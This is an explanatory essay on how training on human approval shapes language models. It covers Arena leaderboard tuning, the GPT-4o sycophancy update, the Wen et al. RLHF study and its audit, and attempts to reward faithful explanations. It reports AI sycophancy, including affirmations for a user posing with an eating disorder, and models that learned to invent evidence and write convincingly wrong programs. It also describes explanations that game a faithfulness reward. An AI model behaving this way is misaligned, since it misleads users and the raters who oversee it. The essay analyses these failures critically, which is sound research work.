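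The same public voted on both versions within days of each other, so a change in the voters is unlikely to explain the gap. The thirty-place gap may also exaggerate the difference between the versions. The Decoder notes that differences in score were often marginal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It is also unclear whose preferences Meta used to tune the higher-ranked version. The company said only that this version was optimized for chat and that it experiments with many versions. The tuning could have relied on Arena votes, paid raters or a reward model trained on either.

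### Adjusting scores for style

Arena already had a tool for estimating how much of a model's score came from presentation. LMSYS, the research organization that then ran the platform, introduced it in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The ordinary ranking fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, giving each model a single strength, s. Style control adds terms for the length of the answers and their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages:

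P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄)

Each z is the difference between the two answers' values on one feature, divided by the sum of those values and then rescaled. For length, the value before rescaling is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). A gap of 20 tokens (pieces of words) therefore gives 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20. The regression estimates the strengths and the style coefficients together, and the new ranking uses only the strengths.

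Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. If two models are equally strong and one answer is longer by a full unit of the rescaled measure, it should win about 56% of the time. The adjustment moved several models a long way in the ranking:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
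|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Formatting seems to matter more when the regression leaves out length. The coefficient for lists was then 0.111 instead of 0.031.

Style control, which adjusts for formatting and length, moved Meta's experimental Maverick only from second place to fifth. The released version ranked 32nd, so formatting and length probably don't account for most of the gap between the two. Tone may account for some of it. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. When LMArena adjusted for tone and emojis as well as style, the experimental Maverick fell in the ranking and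 Claude 3.7 rose. Emojis had almost no effect, with a coefficient of −0.004, and every tone's coefficient was less than a fifth of the one for length.

The tone categories also reflect the content of answers. LMArena's sample of a "very negative" answer correctly told a user that Egypt had never crossed the Golden Gate Bridge and that the question was nonsense. Its "negative" sample got a riddle wrong, concluding that a girl whose brothers each have two sisters has seven sisters, when she has one. A voter could reject that answer without minding its tone. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which LMArena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to insult them.

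LMSYS acknowledges a similar problem with length. An answer to a question that needs reasoning may be longer because it sets out its steps, and those steps may also make it better. Style control would then attribute part of a real improvement to style. This is a serious limitation for explanations, because the adjustment cannot distinguish a necessary step from padding.

### Private testing and training on Arena data

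In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how developers used Chatbot Arena. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models there. They counted 27 unreleased Meta models on the main Arena in the month before Llama 4 came out. Developers could test such variants privately and publish only the best one's score. This resembles preference training, except that voters choose between whole models instead of single answers.

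Choosing the highest of several scores also selects for luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the 17-point gap between the identical copies is well within the margins of error. But margins of about 20 points imply a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true level on average.

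The paper's simulations suggested larger gains, but its figures vary (about 100 points from ten variants in one place, about 50 from 20 in another). LMArena points out that they also depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. It promised to mark a score as provisional until the model had received another 2,000 votes if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. New votes correct for luck but not for the advantage of a variant that actually suits Arena's voters better than it suits other people.

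Singh and colleagues tested whether training on Arena data helps by training three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the platform, the copies beat a Llama model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. Their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, did not improve with more Arena data (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%).

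LMArena correctly replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes, which limits what the experiment shows about voters' tastes. The models were trained on examples, without preference training, and may simply have benefited from practice on similar questions. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. Developers with many models on the platform receive more of these prompts, and Google and OpenAI had each received roughly a fifth of all Arena data.

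### Who votes on Arena

Very little about the voters is public. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the founders' paper, expected most to be hobbyists and researchers interested in language models. Singh and colleagues describe them as leaning towards software developers, and mention a sample of 33,000 prompts with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The mix of voters has also changed. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% of the total in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, and Russian alone rose from 1% to nearly 16% by December 2024.

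The setting in which people rate models may matter as much as who the raters are. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a similar platform run by the French government, warns that visitors to such sites may write short prompts to test the models instead of bringing real tasks. Visitors who are testing models have little reason to check whether an explanation works in practice.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) report differences between demographic groups that Arena's anonymous data could hide. They work at Prolific, which recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models in conversations of at least three turns. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral, a model from the French company Mistral,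 came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it came second and tenth in the same age groups. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so some of these shifts are noise. Still, a developer who tuned a model to young raters could easily end up with one that older people like less.

Voters can also become harder to satisfy without new people joining. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes on unchanged models. In 14 model pairs that voters saw often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose among votes from the same network address, the only way to follow a voter over time. But the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, so voters kept preferring the same models.

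Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, found that voters' tastes in English conversations differed mainly over style, and that their preferences depended heavily on the question. Complex language helped answers about maths or coding but usually hurt those that gave practical advice. On average, voters liked a positive tone and strongly disliked tentative answers. Answers from OpenAI's and Google's models became more assertive over time, while those from Anthropic's models hardly did. This is consistent with some developers following the votes, but Caoui did not test whether the votes caused the change.

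### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing its GPT-4o update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Citing Bloomberg, *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it supplied. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

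OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and mentioned that OpenAI already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, dated 2 May 2025, said the update had added a reward signal based on those clicks, along with fresher data and changes to how memory was used. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

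A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.5 higher than an agreeable one on the main signal, and the agreeable one scores 1 higher on users' clicks. If the clicks have a weight of 10%, the frank answer leads by 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35. If they have a weight of 40%, the agreeable answer leads by 0.1. For a model that began with both equally likely, ideal training at β = 0.1 would make the frank answer 97% likely in the first case and 27% in the second, though only the weights differ. OpenAI did not publish the real weights or an experiment that removed the clicks and left the other changes in place, so the blame placed on the clicks rests on the company's early judgement, not a measurement.

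A thumbs-up also carries less information than a vote between two answers, because the user who clicks it has usually not seen a more candid reply to the same message. If ChatGPT's users became harder to please over time, as Arena's voters did, clicks from different months reflect different standards.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem partly because its user trial relied on much the same kind of evidence as the new reward. The small number of users in the trial seemed to like the new model, but such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, and a model trained to win immediate approval should do well on those. The model also did well on OpenAI's prepared tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The only warning came from some expert testers, who felt that the model's behaviour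 was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive, and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI then said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. It also planned to favour long-term satisfaction over immediate reactions and to offer several default personalities. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than immediate reactions for advice whose results show within weeks, but it would help less with explanations whose errors users never discover.

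### When training increases sycophancy

Evidence that raters reward agreement predates the update. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recount that Sharma and colleagues demonstrated sycophancy in several commercial assistants in 2023, then looked for its source in existing preference data. People were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, with truthfulness and other qualities held constant. Later data are more mixed. Raters for Community Alignment, for example, showed almost no preference for agreement, though its prompts were not designed to contain false beliefs.

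A sycophantic answer may also come with an unfaithful explanation. A model that endorses a claim because the user made it is likely to give other reasons for agreeing, much like the models that followed a professor's opinion without mentioning it.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training increases agreement with a false belief. In the notation used for RLHF above, their result amounts to this:

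odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (m₁ / m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. Because of the exponential, a few answers with high rewards can outweigh many with low ones, especially when β is small.

As a result, strong training can make a model agree with users more often even when raters usually prefer corrections. For example, a model's agreeing answers might be 70% subtle agreement and 30% crude flattery. If raters choose subtle agreement over a correction 55% of the time and crude flattery only 5% of the time, they prefer the correction in 60% of comparisons overall. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, ideal training at β = 1 lowers that share to 47%, but stronger training at β = 0.1 raises it to 84%. The stronger training eliminates the crude flattery, but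 it makes subtle agreement much more common.

Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Drawing several answers and keeping the highest-scored one made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. Because the experiment tested open reward models, we can't infer from the results how sycophantic the current flagship chatbots are.

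Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing. In the invented example, this penalty would be β × log(m₁ / m₀), which takes 0.165 points off the reward of every agreeing answer. Applying it requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, which is difficult when users only imply what they think.

### A particular pool or people in general

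Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters partly reward answers that agree with them. If so, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, as users ordinarily do on Arena and in ChatGPT. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this prediction. If it holds, replacing one group of users with another might change little, whereas having other people judge the same conversations might help a lot.

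The GPT-4o update gives little reason to blame a particular group of users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users "across every culture and context", according to OpenAI. Sharma and colleagues found a preference for agreement in data collected before the update, and the users in OpenAI's trial liked the new model too. The simpler explanation is that many people like agreement and the reward recorded only their immediate reaction. An unusual group could still have had too much influence, because users choose whether to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI has not described those who do.

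The Llama 4 case is harder to judge. Arena's voters are probably more technical than most people, and they rated a version tuned for human preference far above the one Meta released. But Community Alignment's raters also liked lists, so that preference isn't specific to Arena. Arena's voters also rewarded an informal style that PRISM's participants disliked, so the preference for that tone is more likely to be specific to Arena.

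The comparisons that LMArena released, which include the prompts, both answers and the original votes, could help settle this. Researchers could show the same pairs to a sample like the one Petrova and colleagues recruited, and see whether older people, or people who don't write software, choose the experimental Maverick as often as Arena's voters did.

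## An experiment in which training on approval made wrong answers more convincing

Arena votes and ChatGPT clicks record what people approved of, but not whether they were right to approve. Checking that requires questions with known answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used such questions to test whether training on approval makes a model better at a task or only makes its mistakes harder to spot, and found mostly the latter. Other researchers have since found serious faults in how the study trained its models, which affect how far the result applies.

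In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, then argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program for a difficult coding problem. The problems had an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

The researchers trained small open models of about seven billion parameters with RLHF, using three different rewards. For the reading questions, they trained one reward model on 38,716 Chatbot Arena votes and another on 8,525 judgements from an earlier experiment, in which people assessed answers and arguments without a time limit. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the problem's two simplest tests. This imitated the student evaluators, who wrote only two or three simple tests per program in a pilot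 study.

New evaluators then judged the models' output from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the reading questions, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. These evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

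| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, untimed evaluators | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval is the share of outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs they accepted. Correctness hardly improved in any of the three experiments.

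The false positive rates cover only the questions that both versions of a model got wrong. Since each reading question had two options, both versions must have picked the same wrong answer, and only their arguments for it differed. The rise of about 24 points is therefore an unusually clean measure of the explanation's effect.

Higher approval could still have been partly good news, if evaluators had begun to accept correct answers that they used to reject. The published figures allow a rough check. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that evaluators accept, and f the share of wrong ones they accept. Then

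approval = a × t + (1 − a) × f

error rate = a × (1 − t) + (1 − a) × f

Subtracting the second from the first leaves a × (2t − 1). Because a stayed near one half on the reading questions, a change in this difference is roughly the change in t. With the Arena reward, approval rose by 9.4 points and errors by 7.4, so the share of correct answers that evaluators accepted rose by only about 2 points. With the other reward, it fell by about 10 points. After that training, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing, although the study counted "not sure" as a rejection.

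Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the experiment, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. Evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The researchers had also dropped ten of the 45 people they first hired for the reading task, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued, so an unscreened rater pool might well do worse.

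As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead of approval. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. On the reading questions, these models' arguments were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure. So the extra persuasiveness came from rewarding approval, not from reinforcement learning alone.

### What the models learned to write

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the untrained version's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one example, the question was whether redirecting funds to open-access journals would improve publications or give publishers more money. The trained model chose the wrong option and supported it with a quotation full of figures about savings to the British and American economies. The researchers class this quotation as invented. An evaluator agreed with the model because the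 "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". At other times the trained model quoted genuine fragments of the passage that seemed to favour the wrong option, so checking the quotation against the text did not expose the error.

The trained model also defended one option throughout, whereas the untrained model might begin by defending option A and end by defending option B, which revealed its mistake. The trained model's errors about cause and effect were subtler too.

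The programs changed in a similar way. Wrong programs from the trained model had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on running tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's version. But it passed every test the student wrote, while the untrained model's version failed the first one.

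Raters have reason to reward consistency and supporting evidence, which are normally good qualities. The evaluators had been using inconsistency and odd evidence as signs of a wrong answer, and training removed those signs without removing the mistakes. An automatic detector that read the models' internal activity did no better. It had been almost perfect at catching programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on these models it was little better than guessing.

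### From one rater pool to another

The reading model misled people other than those whose ratings had trained it. Arena's voters had judged chatbot answers on any subject, while the earlier experiment's evaluators had judged arguments about passages. Yet training on either pool's judgements raised the Upwork evaluators' false positive rate by almost the same amount, 23.5 percentage points with the Arena reward and 24.1 with the other. This suggests that many raters share the same weaknesses. If so, replacing one ordinary pool with another would not remove those weaknesses.

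The programming experiment doesn't help on this point, because its reward simulated the judgments of the same kind of students who later evaluated the programs. The reading experiments are also limited, because all of their final evaluators were educated native English speakers, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare evaluators of different ability. Giving the same arguments to lawyers, teenagers and people reading in a second language would show how widespread the weakness is.

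AI judges, like human raters, appear to be swayed by arguments to some degree. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human and 13,600 model ratings of how plausible 200 answers to common-sense questions were. Adding a model's arguments for or against an answer shifted both human and model ratings. A reward model can therefore learn to favour the kinds of argument that also sway people outside the original rater pool.

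### Faults in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had meant to build on the study but found problems in its code, which they reported in a 2026 audit titled *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the reading model was given only about the first 480 tokens of each passage, though the passages averaged 5,000. GPT-4o judged the shortened text insufficient to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models received the question, the options and the argument but none of the passage, so they could not tell genuine quotations from invented ones. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, and can raise its reward only by arguing better.

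The auditors then repeated the Arena experiment, giving both the model and the reward the whole passage. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52% to 50%.

This is strong evidence that the original result does not describe what RLHF normally does to correctness. But the auditors go too far when they attribute the problem entirely to the missing text. When they shortened the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the new instructions must therefore account for part of the difference.

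More importantly, they did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the remaining mistakes had become more convincing. Suppose evaluators accepted 70% of those mistakes, as in the original experiment. With 28% of answers wrong, they would accept a wrong answer on about 20% of all questions. The same calculation for the original experiment gives about 35% after training and 22% before it. Readers could therefore be fooled less often overall even if each mistake became much harder to catch.

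Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the experiment with the untimed evaluators' judgements, but the experiment's reward model had the same blind spot. In the programming experiment, training truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The auditors doubt that this explains most of the effect in that experiment.

The study's first author told them that human judges in the earlier experiment had not seen the whole passage either. But those judges had other help, including a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. The original team also argued that a reward with this weakness is realistic because raters with little time can't check a long article, and that many companies shorten inputs to save computing power. The argument about raters' time is a reasonable defence of the reward, but it does not justify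 hiding most of the passage from the model that had to answer. The paper mentioned neither omission when it described its procedure as standard.

The experiment is best understood as a test of what approval teaches a model when whoever gives the approval can't check the truth. Developers can usually avoid this problem when they reward correctness, by supplying the right documents. It is normal when they reward faithfulness, because raters can't see the model's computation, just as these reward models couldn't see the passage. The missing passage therefore makes the study weaker evidence about correctness but a closer parallel to the problem of rewarding faithful explanations.

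Wen and colleagues measured correctness, not faithfulness, so their experiment is only a parallel. But the audit offers some evidence about faithfulness. The original starting model chose B for 88.5% of the questions, and the copies that the auditors trained with the original code chose it about 98% of the time. A model that nearly always picks the same letter isn't basing its answers on the passage, so arguments that cite the passage can't be its real reasons. If the original trained models behaved the same way, their explanations were mostly unfaithful, like the starting model's, and training mainly made them easier to believe.

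*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also links approval to misleading language. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, but on questions about politics, vague "weasel words" increased by 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. These counts are weaker evidence than mistaken judgements by readers, because people can dismiss empty rhetoric.

### Explanations that nobody trained to mislead

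A model can argue convincingly for a wrong answer even without faulty training. In an experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025), explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. The explanations also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. High-school graduates judged answers to university-entrance problems in maths, physics and chemistry that most of the graduates could not solve. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which writes text called a reasoning trace before its answer. Half of the answers were wrong.

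| Shown with the answer | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted correct answers | Found it helpful for understanding how the AI got its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% | 60.4% | – |
| Argument for the answer | 58.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 54.0% | 75.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 51.0% | 66.0% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures support this only weakly. In each condition, 25 participants judged four wrong answers each, so the increase from 54.2% to 58.0% amounts to about four judgements and could easily be chance. The increase for correct answers was much larger, at about 14 points. The lower acceptance of wrong answers with arguments on both sides is promising, but with so few participants it could also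 be chance.

The last column is more relevant to faithfulness. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered, so they could not show how R1 had reached its answer. Participants still found them the most helpful for understanding how R1 had reached its answer, and found R1's own trace the least helpful. Traces can also be unfaithful, and they are hard to read. But raters told to reward explanations that reveal a model's reasoning might reward text unconnected to it.

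Explanations can also help people catch mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. When participants saw only the AI's answer, they recovered from its mistakes 27.5% of the time. With a model's explanation, they did so 47.5% of the time, and they also agreed more often when the AI was right. A likely reason for the contrast is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check an explanation, while a physics problem requires knowledge that the high-school graduates mostly lacked.

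In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a model that keeps misleading them. Participants discussed reasoning questions with a model that argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently right adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the right adviser 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time, so they did not learn to distrust the wrong one. The researchers had instructed the model to persuade, which makes these conversations more extreme than ordinary chatbot use. But raters who compare answers usually work without feedback too, and may never find out which explanations fooled them.

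### Whether expertise protects people

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested people with some training in the subject: 257 medical students, who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with an AI's help. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. On average, they raised accuracy by 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would lower average accuracy only if the AI was right less than 44% of the time.

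Beginners may not get even that benefit. In a trial with 111 novice medical students, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it.

The most direct comparison of experts and lay people is a study of skin disease in *Nature Medicine*. Zewe describes it for MIT News in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Lay participants trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague or generic ones more convincing. Wrong explanations did not mislead primary care physicians, who did best when they saw the AI's prediction alone. But the two groups had different tasks, since lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous and physicians listed the diseases that a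 picture might show.

A further comparison partly answers this objection. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that medical students given the same task as the physicians deferred to wrong advice more than the experienced doctors did. The lead author, Orson Xu, thinks that experts check an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced people treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

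Experience does not always protect people this well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The suggestions came without explanations, and the radiologists had first rated a set of mammograms for which every suggestion was right.

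Among specialists, the form of an explanation may matter as well. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with or without help from GPT-4. Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help. When both the model's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, about as often as radiologists who saw little or no explanation. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, gave the model's wrong first choice 80% of the time.

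That contrast is less certain than it looks, because GPT-4 made only four to seven mistakes in each format, and not always on the same cases. Some radiologists might also have made the same mistakes without GPT-4's help. On the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

Experienced specialists would probably reward fewer convincing mistakes than lay raters would. But the specialists in these studies judged models that had not been trained on their approval. Wen and colleagues' students knew how to program, but they still accepted more wrong programs after training had adapted the model to the simple tests they relied on. Specialists also have checking habits, and a model trained on their approval could learn which mistakes those habits miss.

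## Training explanations to be faithful instead of approved

If training on approval makes mistakes harder to spot, a developer could try rewarding faithfulness directly. Raters can't supply that reward, because they see the model's text but not its computation. Researchers can learn something about the computation by changing the prompt and seeing whether the model's answer changes. They can then check whether its explanation mentions what they changed.

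### Testing an explanation by changing the question

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the test with an imaginary case. Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and a model has to decide whether Jordan wanted to be helpful or to take credit. It answers "to be helpful". The researchers then add the word "secretly" before "stayed late", and the model switches to "to take credit". Nothing else in the prompt changed, so the word must have caused the switch. A faithful explanation would mention it, for instance by pointing out that Jordan hid what he was doing. An explanation that left it out would be unfaithful even if it sounded sensible.

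The test works in the other direction too. If the answer stays the same, an explanation that cites the word as a reason is misleading. Each question therefore has one of four outcomes:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits the word |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| Answer stayed the same | Unfaithful | Faithful |

Some earlier tests used only the top row, so a model could pass them by mentioning everything. Cheah and colleagues use a score called Phi-CCT, which is the correlation between changed answers and mentions across a whole dataset. Let a be the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention, b the share of the other words that they mention, and m the share of all words that they mention. If half of the words changed the answer, then

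Phi-CCT = (a − b) / (2 × √(m × (1 − m)))

A model that mentions 80% of the words that changed its answer and 20% of those that didn't scores 0.6. One that mentions both kinds equally often scores 0, whether it mentions many words or few.

Phi-CCT would miss the influence of a word that made a model much less sure of its answer without changing the answer. It also checks only whether an explanation mentions the one factor that the researchers varied, so the rest of the explanation could be invented.

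### Turning the score into a reward

A correlation requires many examples, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each explanation, so Cheah and colleagues gave an explanation 1 point if it fell into one of the two faithful cells of the table and 0 otherwise. The model wrote 16 explanations for each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Half of the insertions had changed the starting model's answer. Without this balance, a model might have earned a high reward by never mentioning the insertions.

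The researchers trained two open eight-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on two kinds of insertion. One was a random word, placed where the sentence would still sound natural. The other was a sentence suggesting a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The table shows each model's Phi-CCT before and after training, measured on the kind of insertion it had trained on.

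| Model | Insertion | New questions, same tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Random word | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Qwen3 | Random word | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| Llama 3.1 | Suggested answer | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Qwen3 | Suggested answer | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

On a balanced dataset, a score of 0.664 means that at most 83% of the explanations fall into the faithful cells, compared with at most 52% for the same model before training. This large improvement required no judgement from a rater.

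Results on held-out tasks varied widely, and the best score, 0.691, came from one model and one kind of insertion. For random words, both models stayed close to zero. Llama's score rose by more than the margins of error, but only from slightly below zero to slightly above it, and Qwen3's hardly changed.

The difference may arise because the model writes its explanation after seeing its answer. If the teacher suggested C, the suggestion probably changed the answer if the model chose C, and probably didn't if it chose A. The model could learn to mention the teacher whenever its answer matches the suggestion. Anyone reading the transcript could apply the same rule, so it requires no insight into the model's own computation. A random word offers no such clue. In that case, the disclosures would still be accurate and useful, but the training would not have taught the model to report causes in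 general.

Cheah and colleagues see a hint of a more general skill, citing a score of 0.178 on suggested answers for Llama trained only on random words. Their results table lists that score for the reverse case, training on suggested answers and testing on random words. For the case they describe, the table lists 0.057, barely above the untrained model's 0.038.

Detecting an influence and disclosing it also seem to be separate skills. The researchers trained another version of Qwen3 to answer yes or no when asked whether a random word had changed its answer. The correlation between its replies and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.55 on new questions, but models trained this way did not mention the influence in their explanations.

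### Costs and loopholes

Cheah and colleagues did not measure whether their training made the models less accurate. The reward applied only to the explanations, but the same network produces the answers, so the training could have raised or lowered accuracy. They also did not ask people whether the new explanations were clear or convincing.

They did look for two ways of gaming the reward. A model might copy large parts of the prompt to make sure it mentioned the insertion, but the overlap between explanations and prompts did not grow significantly. It might also write less to avoid mentioning the wrong thing, and explanations did become shorter, especially when they left the insertion out. A shorter explanation is less likely to cite a false cause, but it also gives the reader less to check.

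One of the paper's examples shows another loophole. Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the model must say what Remy will want to do next. Inserting the odd word "tutorially" into one option made the model switch from that option to one in which Remy needed to make sure the directions were accurate. After training, one model explained this choice by writing that Remy would not worry about whether the directions were accurate or organized in a "tutorially" fashion. This explanation contradicts the answer and doesn't mention that the word affected the choice, but it earned the full reward because it contained the word.

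The labels used for training can also go out of date. The researchers recorded which insertions changed the starting model's answers and used those records throughout training. They acknowledge that the trained model's answers may have drifted towards the old records, which would raise the score without improving the explanations. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final scores used the old answers or new ones, so it is unclear how large this problem is.

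Training models to explain themselves better can make their explanations more misleading. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that models' explanations help an observer predict their behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used the same kind of test on two Qwen models before and after training them to explain their behaviour. Before training, the explanations didn't help the observers, which were other language models. After training, they helped weak observers but made strong ones' predictions worse. The trained models had learned to say confidently and specifically what would change their behaviour. Human raters would probably have liked that confidence, but the models were often wrong.

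### Giving the judge the missing information

Another approach keeps training on approval but tells the judge what the response leaves out. Ferreira and colleagues also tried this in the experiments with the forbidden maths book and the occupational stereotypes. They ran each prompt a second time without the forbidden information. If the model's answer changed, they added a sentence to its original response admitting that it had used the information. The reward model scored the response only after this step, so the model could no longer gain by hiding its use of the information.

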